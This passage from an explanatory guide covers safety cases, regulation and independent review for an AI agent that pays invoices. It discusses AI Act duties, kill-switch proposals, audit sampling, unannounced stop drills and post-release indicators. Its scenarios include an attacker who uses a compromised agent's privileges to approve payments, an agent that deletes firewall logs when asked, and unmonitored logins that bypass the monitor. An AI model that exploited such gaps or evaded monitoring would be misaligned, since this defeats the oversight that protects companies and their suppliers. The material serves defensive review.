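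The article also requires a provider to inform the authorities before it alters the system during its investigation in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The payments company would still want to stop the faulty agent at once, but it should save a copy of the agent's configuration before correcting anything.

### State laws on frontier developers

The frontier AI laws of California and New York apply to companies that develop the largest models, not to those that only use them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act places its strictest duties on developers with yearly revenue above 500 million dollars whose models took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. These developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, defined as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars of damage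 in a single incident. The worst event in the payments company's estimate, a loss of 300,000 euros, is thousands of times smaller than that damage threshold.

The published framework must describe how the developer uses outside parties to assess those risks and its safeguards, but the law doesn't require the developer to commission an independent audit. An earlier draft would have required yearly audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. New York's RAISE Act is similar in scope and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

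Even a thorough audit of the developer would support only a small part of the payments company's safety case. It could make the developer's statements about the model more credible, which is useful because the company can't check them itself. But an auditor who examines safeguards against mass-casualty attacks has no reason to test how often the model swaps two digits of an account number.

### What the cyber agencies advise

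Official guidance is more detailed than the laws and covers ordinary companies, but they don't have to follow it. The fullest example is *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five partner agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced it on 1 May.

One of its scenarios closely resembles the payments company's case. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks the agent's permissions only at launch. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, then uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments. No alert goes off, and the audit logs show a trusted agent doing things it had permission to do, so the activity looks legitimate and detection is delayed.

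The agencies' recommendations fit the three controls fairly closely:

- Observability: monitor the agent's internal processes, tool calls and changes of privilege as well as its inputs and outputs, and use several independent monitors to check its reports against system logs.
- Override: make it possible to interrupt a task while it runs, have designers or operators decide which actions need approval, and set the agent to stop and escalate when a situation is uncertain.
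- Records: keep agents where they have no write access to the logs, and hold any request to delete an audit record until a person has reviewed it.

The last of these addresses another of their scenarios, in which an insider asks an agent to install a security patch and also "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions allow it to.

The guidance sets no detection rates or time limits. This is understandable, because it is written for everyone from small firms to defence ministries and the right numbers depend on the harm window. But a company could follow every recommendation and still cancel its wrong payments too late, for example after 61 minutes.

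The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. I doubt that the work of an agent connected to the bank qualifies. The payments company could argue that the hold, the 5,000-euro limit and the daily cap make the remaining risk low. It would then be using its safety case to justify departing from the guidance, and it should tell the reviewer so.

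The agencies warn that weaknesses in existing evaluations can make it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably. The company can avoid part of this problem by making narrower claims. For example, testers can establish whether the payment service cancels a payment within 5 minutes without knowing everything an attacker might persuade the agent to do.

### The UK's interim advice

In May, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), one of the six agencies, published more practical guidance for organisations. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, they should decide before deployment who owns the system, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it. The payments company could name someone for each role, but the person who can stop the agent might still be unavailable when an alert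 arrives.

After the summer's incidents, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called for real-time oversight and plans for responding to the unexpected. He warned that relying on detection after the fact "will not be enough". The NCSC issued more advice on 20 August. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* describes it as interim advice, published in a blog post, that formal guidance will eventually replace.

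According to Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*, organisations should always run agents in a robust sandbox and always be able to halt an agent's activity immediately. They should also make it as easy as possible for others to see where the agent's activity comes from. Doing so could have saved time after the Hugging Face breach.

"Immediately" is a stricter standard than anything in Article 14, but it applies only to the agent's activity, not to a payment the agent instructed half an hour earlier. Harshil Parikh of the software company Checkmarx commented that someone has to be able to stop an agent "without a meeting", and the drills should test this.

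### Auditability in the Singapore Consensus and in standards

More than 100 contributors from 13 countries worked on the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities in AI safety. In a companion report, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) set out ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents. Under the auditability principle, authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions while it runs and afterwards.

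They divide the work between organisations. Developers should build logs that capture inputs, tool calls, parameters, results and reasoning, including plans that the agent rejected. Deployers should protect the logs, make tampering evident and set up alerts on the data. When several agents work together, whoever coordinates them has to keep their separate audit trails coherent. For example, a payments company that bought its invoice reader from one vendor and its payment agent from another would have to connect the two trails.

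Article 12 of the AI Act requires automatic recording but does not explicitly require that later changes be detectable. Bengio and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the Act's requirements when they describe regulators as converging on audit trails that are automatic, tamper-evident and complete enough to reconstruct what happened. A company that wants tamper evidence has to base that requirement on the guidance or on its own safety case.

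They separate auditability from legibility, which is whether people can understand the record. A trace of several million tokens may let someone reconstruct every step but be no help to a clerk who has 30 minutes. They also acknowledge research showing that a model's written reasoning doesn't always match how it reached its answer, so logging the reasoning may not show why the agent chose an account.

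Bengio and colleagues acknowledge a large gap in the principles, which address agents that are compromised, misused or malfunctioning, but not agents that work as engineered and effectively pursue the wrong goals. They also leave the retirement of agents to future work, including how to preserve audit evidence after an organisation shuts an agent down.

Technical standards fill in some of the details. OpenTelemetry, a software monitoring project, defines common names for agents' actions so that tools from different vendors can read the same trace. ISO/IEC 24970 deals specifically with logging in AI systems. The UK government's Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI formed the basis for a European standard from the standards body ETSI. The code requires operators to log system and user actions ("shall") but only recommends that they analyse the logs ("should"), so a company can meet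 the mandatory part without anyone reading them.

### The dispute over kill switches

So far the duty to stop an agent has fallen on whoever runs it, but some British politicians want the state to be able to do it too. In May 2026, with support from Control AI, a group that campaigns for stricter regulation, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that the amendment would let a minister shut down data centres or AI systems that pose a catastrophic risk to lives, essential services or national security.

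The proposal would also require data centre operators to install the equipment needed to carry out a shutdown order and to hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, they could resume only once they had taken measures against the risk and introduced monitoring. The government would have to give as much notice as possible so that operators could challenge the order in the High Court. This would protect them against a mistaken order, but in a real emergency the notice could use up much of the harm window.

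In September, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones tabled a similar amendment in the House of Lords. He argued that the government has no clear legal power to direct an emergency shutdown. This is a fair point even if the power would rarely be useful, because the government should know before an emergency whether it can lawfully order a shutdown.

The UK government rejected the idea of an AI kill switch. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models in the UK would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere. The government considers companies responsible for developing their products safely. It is looking at further targeted measures but wants them to be proportionate.

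The objection about foreign models is strong if the aim is to stop a dangerous model everywhere, but weaker against Sobel's proposal, which concerns data centres in the UK. Andrea Miotti, who runs Control AI, gives the example of a UK data centre used for cyberattacks. Closing it would stop the attack, at least until the attacker moved to another country.

Proportionality is the harder problem for supporters, because a data centre usually has many customers. Suppose the payments company's monitor runs in a building that the government closes because of another firm's AI. If the payment service runs elsewhere, it will keep sending unmonitored payments to the bank unless the company has set it to hold payments during an outage. An order against a single AI system would do less damage, but officials would first have to identify the system and locate all its running copies.

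In *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, Smith (2026) argues for containment instead of kill switches. The technology journalist Ross Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reports the view that British firms also need to depend less on foreign technology. Containment and a shutdown power are compatible, and a good sandbox would make it easier to know what to shut down.

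On 19 October the government tabled its own amendment to the bill, intended to help it understand how AI cyber incidents happen and stop them recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Further legislation and a consultation with industry would follow. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* expects the focus to be on reporting and disclosure, and adds that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity linked to its agents. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has promised work on how to contain such incidents and support the people affected, according to Professional Security's *Minister on AI, comment* (2026). The two sides may therefore be closer than the September exchange suggested, though reporting alone won't stop an attack in progress.

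California is at an earlier stage. A 2026 executive order calls for recommendations on emergency shutoffs, and whoever writes them will have to decide who may order a shutdown and what else the shutdown may turn off.

### Each duty beside the claim it helps

A company that complies with these rules will have useful material for its safety case, but each duty leaves something for the company to prove:

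| Duty or recommendation | Claim it helps to support | Gap it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12: record events automatically | The record contains what the agent did | Logs don't show that anyone detects harm from them, or that nobody has altered them |
| AI Act, Articles 19 and 26: keep logs for six months | An investigator can trace an old payment | Some faults come to light later, and the entries may lack the approver's name |
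| AI Act, Article 14: allow people to override and stop the system | Staff can stop a wrong payment | The stop may come after the money has left |
| AI Act, Article 26: assign competent people with authority | An authorised person decides in time | That person may be away, or may approve without looking |
| AI Act, Article 72: monitor performance after release | Fault and detection rates stay within their limits | Faults that nobody notices don't appear in the data |
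| AI Act, Article 73: report serious incidents | The company learns of its failures and corrects them | Small losses don't count, and the clock starts only at discovery |
| California and New York: disclose catastrophic risks and incidents | The model's developer manages its most severe risks | The model may still misread invoices |
| Six agencies: give agents no write access to logs | The agent can't rewrite its own history | Harmful actions under a trusted login still look legitimate |
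| UK interim advice: be able to halt an agent immediately | The agent gives no new instructions after a stop | Payments already in the hold still go out |
| Singapore Consensus: make decisions reconstructible | An investigator can establish what happened | The reconstruction may take weeks, and the hold lasts an hour |

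## How a reviewer tests the case

A company that meets all its legal duties still has to persuade a reviewer that its controls prevent harm. Most of what it sends will show only that the controls exist. The reviewer can go further by putting the same six questions to every control. For the cancellation of a payment, good answers would be:

1. Does it exist? The payment service has a cancel function, and staff know where to find it.
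2. Does its design fit this hazard? A cancellation takes effect within the 60-minute hold.
3. Is it active in the deployed configuration? The live payment service, and not just the test version, accepts cancellations from the clerks on duty today.
4. Has it worked over a period? The bank's data show that no money left for any payment that staff cancelled in the last three months.
5. Does it reduce the harm? Fewer wrong payments reach the bank than would without it, which also depends on alerts arriving in time.
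6. Has someone independent confirmed it? A person who neither built the control nor answers for its results has repeated the tests.

The order saves work, because a reviewer has little reason to study three months of cancellations if the live service no longer accepts them. OpenAI's monitoring before the Hugging Face breach would have failed the third question, because it wasn't running in the evaluations where the breach began.

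### Design and operation

Financial auditors distinguish between a control's design and its operation. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board sets the rules for audits of companies listed in the US. Under its standard *AS 2201*, a control is designed effectively if it would prevent or detect serious errors when competent people with the necessary authority operate it as prescribed. It operates effectively if such people do operate it that way. Suppose a clerk must check every change to a supplier's bank details against a letter from the supplier. The design may be good, but the control doesn't operate effectively if the clerk marks the check as done without opening the letter.

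The standard also ranks four ways of testing a control, from weakest to strongest evidence: asking staff, watching them, inspecting documents, and performing the control again. Asking staff is never enough on its own. To check whether clerks compare the letters, a reviewer should take 20 accounts the clerks accepted and repeat the comparison.

According to the PCAOB's *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013), a signature on a review is little or no evidence that the review was effective, and auditors can't infer from an absence of errors that a control works. For example, if an agent made no wrong payments in March, the monitor had nothing to catch, so the absence of errors that month is no evidence that the monitor works.

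Companies that sell software services often give their customers a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant examines controls over areas such as security and availability. AccountingTools' *The difference between SOC Type 1 and Type 2 reports* explains that a Type 1 report covers the system's description and the design of its controls, while a Type 2 report also covers how the controls operated over a period. The US Department of Labor's *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022) adds that a Type 2 report describes the auditor's tests and their results.

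The payments company should ask its payment service for a Type 2 report, but that may not answer the fifth question. The auditor judges the controls against the provider's own commitments, so a provider that promises to process cancellations within two hours could get a clean report and still be too slow for a 60-minute hold. The provider may also leave its subcontractors' controls out of the description.

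### Sampling in both directions

To find payments missing from the audit record, the reviewer has to start from the bank's list of transactions. The PCAOB's *AS 2315* explains that auditors can't find omitted items by sampling recorded ones. If they suspect that a company left sales out of its accounts, they can start from the shipping documents. For the payments agent, the reviewer gets the list directly from the bank and looks for each transaction in the record. If a payment has no entry, either it took a route that the logging software doesn't cover or someone removed the entry.

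The reviewer can find false entries by taking entries from the record and checking them against the bank's data. The most important false entries are those that report a cancellation when the money left anyway, because the company has then counted a loss as a success. The agent's controls stop only eight or nine wrong payments a month, so the reviewer can check every reported cancellation.

A sample can easily miss a gap. If 60 of 10,000 payments have no entry, a random sample of 100 payments has only a 45% chance of including one of them. A computer can compare the full list of payments with the full list of entries in minutes, so the reviewer should use sampling only for checks that need a person, such as comparing an account number with the original invoice.

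The reviewer should decide what failure rate is acceptable before testing, or they will be tempted to accept whatever rate they find. The PCAOB suggests 5% or less if the auditor relies mainly on the sample, and 10% or more if other tests support the sample. For the payments agent, the reviewer can take the rate from the claim being tested.

Some of the sampled payments will lack documents. The reviewer can first count these payments as failures and see whether the conclusion changes. If it does, the reviewer needs other evidence, such as the login records for the approval screen. The reason the documents are missing also matters, because it may cast doubt on the honesty of managers or staff.

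### Hidden faults and an unannounced stop

The company tested its monitor on faults its own testers chose, and its engineers may have tuned the monitor to catch them. The reviewer should therefore bring new faults, which could include an invoice in a language the company rarely sees or an email announcing a change of bank a week before the invoice arrives. Someone at the payment service has to know about these faults so that no money is sent, but that person must not help answer the alerts.

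The reviewer puts each faulty invoice in the mailbox and records whether the payment would have gone out. The PCAOB tells auditors to treat controls that work only in combination as a single procedure, so a failure by the monitor, the clerks or the payment service counts as a failure of the whole procedure.

Auditors also have to vary their tests from year to year to keep them unpredictable. If a reviewer uses the same forged letterhead every year, the test will soon measure whether staff remember it rather than whether they can spot a forgery.

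For the unannounced stop, the reviewer and a director agree on a two-week period for the test and on how long the agent may be down. The reviewer picks the moment, such as 16:50 on the last working day of the month, and asks the clerk on duty to stop the agent and freeze every payment in the hold. The reviewer then checks the payment service's own data to see whether this worked. If the clerk starts to explain how a stop would work, the reviewer should ask for the stop itself, since an explanation is the weakest kind of evidence.

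### Reconstructing one episode

The most direct test of the audit record is to have an outsider reconstruct an episode from it. The reviewer picks the episode and gives the outsider the records and half a day to work, without access to the staff. If the outsider would have to ask somebody a question, the record has a gap. One of the hidden faults is a good choice of episode because the reviewer already knows what happened.

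Solozobov (2026), in *DEMM-Bench*, sets out eight kinds of question that records should answer about an agent's decision. For a payment, they would be:

- Who or what sent the instruction?
- On whose authority did it act, and who approved the payment?
- What did the agent request, and what did the payment service do?
- Which rule applied at the time?
- Why did the agent choose this account?
- Which files, tools and accounts did it use or change?
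- Which versions of the model, its instructions and its tools were running?
- How well supported is each answer? For example, is there a signed entry, or only the agent's own statement?

DEMM-Bench measures how often simple checks accept records that lack the information needed to answer the question at hand. Solozobov generated 64 artificial cases from eight kinds of record, including workflow traces, signed delegations of authority and logs of blocked tool calls. For each kind, one case was complete and the other seven each had a particular defect, such as a missing policy, conflicting identities or no information except the final action. The records were therefore sufficient in 8 cases and insufficient in 56.

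| Rule for accepting the records | Cases accepted | Cases accepted wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| A trace exists | 56 | 48 |
| The records have a valid format | 56 | 48 |
| A signed or hash-chained ledger exists | 40 | 32 |
| Four kinds of document are all present | 8 | 0 |
| The records pass a check designed for their type | 8 | 0 |

The rule that accepts a case if a trace exists was wrong in 75% of all cases, and the rule that accepts a case if a ledger exists was wrong in 50%. These two rules and the format rule accepted every case in which the policy or the delegated authority was missing. The payments company's record had the same kind of defect because it omitted the approver's name, and a reviewer who checked only for a hash chain would have passed it.

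These percentages don't show how common poor records are, because 87.5% of the cases were defective by design. A rule that accepted every case would have been wrong at that same rate. The three loose rules are deliberately simple, and the two strict ones may do worse on real records. Solozobov warns that a complete set of documents can still lack the policy in force or the authority behind a decision.

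The benchmark also tested a program that assesses each of the eight properties separately. The program never wrongly accepted a case, but a rule that rejected every case wouldn't either. It classified only 56% of the properties correctly, and only 25% of those about what the agent was allowed to do and what it did. People still have to locate the gaps, because a program like this can correctly reject a record but be wrong about what is missing, and the company might then repair the wrong part.

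### Checkpoints and unmonitored routes

To verify the hash chain, the reviewer gets an old checkpoint directly from the bank and recalculates it from the company's entries. The reviewer should also change one digit in a copy of the record and run the company's checking software on the copy, to confirm that the software detects the change and doesn't just approve every record.

The comparison with the bank's transactions finds only routes that somebody has used. To find the others, the reviewer asks the bank and the payment service for every login that can move money and compares the list with the logins the monitor covers. A tester then tries to send one euro through each uncovered login to another of the company's own accounts. If the euro arrives and the monitor has no record of it, the agent or an intruder could use the same route. The reviewer can also ask clerks how they would pay a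 supplier if the agent were down, since they may know of an old upload page that nobody has listed.

### Why reviewers should look for reasons to doubt

A reviewer who expects the agent to be safe can run all these tests and still choose the easy cases. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, and to judge that evidence less strictly. The loss of Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, shows how much a similar attitude can damage a safety case. The aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006 after leaking fuel touched a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died.

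Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review of the Nimrod accident, recalls in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that the manufacturer took four years to produce the aircraft's safety case and charged several hundred thousand pounds. None of the people who operated and maintained the aircraft at its home base took part, and few knew that the case existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session. The manufacturer had not properly closed or mitigated 40% of the risks, including the fatal one. The case did not address the lack of fire suppression in a bay where fuel and very hot pipes were close together.

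The review's summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, blames a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Preparing the case became a paperwork exercise. According to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, the task was to show from old documents that the aircraft was safe, and nobody was assigned to look for gaps. The payments company would make the same mistake if it assumed the agent was safe because it had paid thousands of invoices and few suppliers had complained.

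Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "Risk Cases" to draw attention to managing risk instead of assuming safety. The Military Aviation Authority's *5 years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014) records that the British government accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations, but not this one.

A reviewer can get much of the benefit without the new name by listing defeaters for each important claim before reading the company's evidence. For the claim about cancellations, the list might include a clerk who gives in to an angry supplier, drills held only on quiet days, and a second login that bypasses the hold. The clerks can add to the list because they know how the work is really done.

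Each defeater then needs an outcome. New evidence may remove it, or the company may change the system. If the defeater remains, managers must decide whether to accept the risk. The reviewer should keep answered defeaters in the safety case so the next reader can check the answers.

Looking for doubts is also efficient. The PCAOB notes that auditors generally need less evidence to conclude that a control isn't working than to conclude that it is. For example, one euro sent through an unmonitored login disproves the claim that the company monitors every payment, even if a thousand other payments were monitored.

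A determined reviewer can always think of another defeater, so reviewers should rank defeaters by the loss they would cause and stop when none of those left could change the verdict. Haddon-Cave complained that military safety cases gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and a list of defeaters can have the same fault. The PCAOB does not expect a control to work without a single deviation, and a reviewer shouldn't either.

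### A short review of the payments agent

Suppose the company has acted on its loss estimate. Flagged payments now stay on hold until someone clears them, a deputy covers lunch breaks, and the approval screen records the approver's name. The company expects about 0.66 wrong payments a month to reach the bank, which is within the managers' limit of one, and wants approval to run the agent for a year. A former fraud investigator and a software engineer spend ten working days on the review, spread over a month. They find the following:

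- Bank to record: the bank lists 10,000 payments, but the record contains only 9,940. All 60 missing payments came from a login that a developer had set up to try out a new version of the agent. They went to the right accounts, but the monitor received none of them.
- Record to bank: the record reports nine cancellations, and the bank confirms that no money left.
- Approvals: in a sample of 50 payments above the limit, four have no approver's name. Staff approved these on their phones, and the phone version of the screen doesn't record the name.
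- Hidden faults: the controls stopped 28 of 30. The monitor missed one. It flagged the other, but a clerk cleared it after the engineer, posing as the supplier, had phoned three times to demand the money.
- Unannounced stop: the clerk froze the payments in the hold within four minutes and ended the agent's process two minutes later. No more money left.
- Reconstruction: an outsider correctly identified the account, the invoice, the alert and the clerk for the payment that was wrongly cleared, but couldn't tell why the clerk had cleared it.
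- Checkpoint: the record matches the bank's copy. The accountants had received no checkpoints for eight days because their mailbox was full, and nobody had noticed.

Two failures in 30 would mean about 0.7 wrong payments a month, close to the company's estimate. But by the same calculation as for the drills, the true failure rate could be as high as 20%, or two wrong payments a month, so the test is encouraging but doesn't establish the claim. At two wrong payments a month, the company could lose up to 10,000 euros, which it can afford.

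The developer's login is a more serious problem, because the results for the monitor say nothing about payments that it never receives. The reviewers therefore approve the agent for three months, not a year, on these conditions:

- Before the three months start, the company withdraws the developer's login, and the reviewers confirm that the payment service rejects it and that no other unmonitored login can move money.
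- Also before the start, the phone screen records the approver's name, or the company turns it off.
- A clerk who wants to clear a flagged payment first calls the supplier on a number already on file, then records the reason for clearing it.
- Staff receive an alert whenever a checkpoint fails to reach the bank or the accountants.
- The payment limit falls to 2,500 euros until the changed system has faced 46 new hidden faults with no more than one failure. That result would show with 95% confidence that it stops at least 90% of wrong payments of the kinds tested.

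With the lower limit, two wrong payments a month would cost at most 5,000 euros, not counting any that people approve by mistake. This is no more than the managers accepted when they allowed one payment of up to 5,000 euros. The managers could instead keep the higher limit and accept the larger possible loss in writing. If the company insists on keeping the developer's login, the reviewers should refuse approval, however good the other results are.

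### Independence, access and competence

People who would have to explain a bad result should not review the case. *MASSC Issue 3*, the Military Aviation Authority's manual on safety cases for British military aircraft, describes the awkward position of the Ministry of Defence, which both creates the risk and regulates it. The ministry keeps its regulator organisationally separate so that no one part of it both prepares the safety argument and declares it acceptable. At the payments company, the finance director, rather than the team that built the agent, could appoint the reviewers and agree their fee before anyone knows the verdict.

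An independent review can still be poor. QinetiQ, a defence company, was the independent adviser for the Nimrod safety case, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. The review found that QinetiQ and the ministry "did not ask some intelligent questions", according to Human Factors 101.

Financial auditors also fall short, although they are independent and closely regulated. The PCAOB's *Observations From 2010 Inspections of Domestic Annually Inspected Firms* (2012) reports that in 46 of 309 inspected audits, or 15%, the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion on the client's internal controls. The share across all audits may be lower, because the PCAOB tends to inspect riskier ones.

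Reviewers need to understand the system they are reviewing. Haddon-Cave describes consultants who wrote safety cases for types of aircraft they may never have examined. A reviewer of the payments agent needs to know about payment fraud and agent software, and enough statistics to see that 28 successes out of 30 don't prove a 90% success rate. Few people know all of this, so two reviewers are better than one. Challenging a case is also a different skill from building one, and Kelly, whom Haddon-Cave cites, finds that the skill of challenging is too often missing.

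The reviewers must have the complete record, data straight from the bank, permission to plant faults and order a stop, and the chance to speak privately with the clerks. If the company refuses any of these, the reviewers should list the claims they couldn't test. An inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash heard that safety auditors tended to follow paper trails instead of checking what was actually happening, and reviewers who get only documents can't make that check.

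Companies will object to the cost. At 1,000 euros a day each, two reviewers would cost 20,000 euros for ten days, more than the 12,600 euros a month the company stood to lose on its earlier pessimistic estimate. The full review is still justified because this agent pays out large sums without anyone's approval, and the review found a login that nobody was monitoring. A smaller review would be reasonable if the agent could only read invoices. To save money, the company can compare the bank's list with the record using its own staff and have the reviewers repeat part of the work. The Nimrod case showed that a high price is no sign of quality.

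Secrecy is the more reasonable objection, because a fraudster who learned that the monitor ignores payments below 200 euros would send invoices for 190. SOC 2 reports deal with this by restricting who may use them. The US Department of Labor lists the permitted users as customers, business partners and regulators who know enough about the system, and these readers see the tests and results. A related report, SOC for Cybersecurity, is suitable for anyone but gives the auditor's opinion without describing the tests.

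The payments company could likewise give the full review to its managers and its bank, and a short version to suppliers. Suppliers would have to trust an opinion they can't check, so the short version should at least name the reviewers, disclose who paid them and list any tests the company refused. The company should still not withhold evidence from the reviewers, who can sign a confidentiality agreement.

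### What companies submit and what to ask next

| Submission | What it shows | What to ask next |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot of a dashboard | The display existed at one moment | Which payments never reach it? Can it show a fault planted today? |
| Written stop procedure | Someone planned a stop | Who is on duty now, and can they stop the agent while the reviewer watches? |
| Settings of an "immutable" store | The store currently refuses edits | Who can change the settings, and who outside the company holds a checkpoint? |
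| Signed approvals | Someone used an approver's login | What was on the screen, and how many requests did that person refuse? |
| Detection rate of 95% | The monitor caught most of the faults in one test | Who chose the faults, how many were there, and did late alerts count as misses? |
| Report of a successful drill | The staff succeeded once | Did they know it was coming, and was it a busy day? |
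| No incidents in six months | Nobody reported one | How would anyone have noticed, and who checked the payments without alerts? |
| SOC 2 Type 1 report | An auditor found the design suitable | Did the controls then work, and for how long? |
| SOC 2 Type 2 report | The controls met the provider's own commitments over a period | Do those commitments fit the 60-minute hold, and which subcontractors does the report leave out? |
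| Model developer's safety tests | The model behaved acceptably in those tests | How often does it misread this company's invoices? |
| Red team report | Certain attacks failed at the time | Which tools, logins and routes did the testers leave out? |
| Earlier approval of the safety case | A reviewer accepted one version | Has the company met the conditions, and is it still running that version? |

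## Keeping the case valid after release

An approval covers the system that the reviewers examined, and that system starts to change soon afterwards. Suppose the payments company meets the reviewers' conditions, gets its 5,000-euro limit back, and then grows from 10,000 to 15,000 payments a month. The agent will make about 15 wrong payments a month instead of 10. Every control works as well as before, but about 0.99 wrong payments a month now reach the bank instead of 0.66. The managers accepted one a month, so growth alone has used up nearly all the margin. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* says that a claim about a deployed system can lapse without an obvious failure.

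### Which tests to repeat

Engineers freeze aircraft software after certification, but *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that AI systems keep changing through retraining, new data and new tools, and that these changes invalidate earlier evidence. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) describes a stricter method, which ties each piece of evidence to one deployment, one set of tests and one mix of cases, and doesn't let evidence from one deployment count for another.

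The payments company can't repeat 300 seeded faults and 60 drills after every change, so it has to work out which claims each change affects:

| Change | What may no longer be true | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New version of the agent's model | The agent makes about 10 wrong payments a month, of the kinds the company tested | Check a sample of live payments, test the monitor on the new model's own errors, and stop the agent once without warning |
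| New instructions (the prompt) | The same, for the payments that the instructions affect | Sample those payments and seed faults among them |
| New tool, such as refunds | The list of hazards is complete, and all money goes through the hold | Search for unmonitored routes, then run whole-chain tests with faulty refunds |
| Wider permissions, such as a higher limit | The payment service refuses what it should, and the loss estimate is right | Send unapproved payments above the new limit, and recalculate the loss |
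| More payments | Alerts and decisions arrive in time, and few enough wrong payments get through | Run timed drills at the new volume, and recalculate the loss |
| New on-call arrangement | An authorised person answers each alert | Run unannounced drills on every shift, using the new people's own logins |

A new rota does not affect how well the monitor reads invoices, so the company can keep its detection results. If the company replaces the monitor's model, it has to repeat the full 300-fault test. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* likewise allows targeted tests after minor changes but may require a new evaluation of the whole system when its authority, core behaviour or exposure to hazards changes.

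Some evidence takes much less work to replace than other evidence. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025), engineers estimate in advance how much work it would take to regenerate the evidence for each claim. After a change, they reopen the affected claims and use these estimates and each claim's importance for safety to decide which to deal with first. The payments company can check in a few minutes that the payment service refuses unapproved payments, but a new set of drills may take weeks. The company could keep a lower payment limit until the drills are finished.

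*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* offers a reusable argument that a system "remains acceptably safe after update U", supported in part by a comparison showing no statistically significant decline from the previous version. This is a weak requirement, because a small test can easily miss a real decline. If the old version of a monitor caught 95 of 100 faults and the new version caught 88 of another 100, the difference would not be significant at the usual 5% level. The paper's case study, on a system that scores government tenders, uses a different argument, so it doesn't test this one.

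*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) reverses the burden of proof by requiring developers to show that an update is not meaningfully worse on any protected capability. An update that made an agent better at reading digits but more likely to mix up suppliers would fail, even if the agent's average score improved. The update must also improve at least one objective chosen in advance, pass governance checks and complete a limited trial deployment successfully.

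The evidence has to come from data gathered after the developers stop changing the update. Otherwise, a version may look best only through luck. If the company tests ten versions of the monitor's instructions on the same 100 faults, and each has a true catch rate of 95%, the best score will average about 98. The company would then overestimate the share of faults the monitor will catch in live use by about three percentage points.

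### Indicators for the case's own assumptions

Some changes happen without anyone telling the company. A vendor may replace the model behind the monitor, or fraudsters may find a better forgery. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, therefore requires safety performance indicators. Koopman and Kane (2021), in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*, define an indicator as a measured quantity with a threshold, linked to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false and somebody has to update the argument. A detection rate on a dashboard becomes an indicator only once the company has decided which claim it supports and how low it may fall.

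Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, and leading indicators give warning before it does. According to Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, UL 4600 does not accept lagging indicators alone. The payments company could use these five, of which the fourth is lagging:

| Claim or assumption | Monthly indicator | Threshold | Action |
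|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor catches enough wrong payments | Seeded faults caught, out of 100 | 90 or fewer | Cut the payment limit to 2,500 euros until staff find and correct the cause |
| The monitor receives every payment | Payments on the bank's list that have no trace | 1 or more | Withdraw the login that sent them |
| The agent makes about 10 wrong payments | Wrong payments found by any means | 17 or more | Return to the agent's previous version |
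| On average, no more than one reaches the bank | Wrong payments that reached the bank | 3 or more | Cut the limit and re-examine the wrong-account branch |
| The supplier register is correct | False account numbers found by phoning suppliers | 1 or more | Hold all payments to recently changed accounts |

The company should choose the actions in advance, because managers with a backlog of unpaid invoices will be tempted to explain away a bad result. The thresholds for seeded faults and wrong payments allow for chance. Even if nothing has changed, each of those three indicators will cross its threshold about one month in 35, so together they will raise about one false alarm a year.

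Koopman and Kane make the same allowance for vehicles. If a safety case permits one incident of some kind per 100 million kilometres, a single incident doesn't refute it, and the company has to look at the history of the whole fleet. An indicator therefore differs from a monitor that shuts down a vehicle or blocks a payment.

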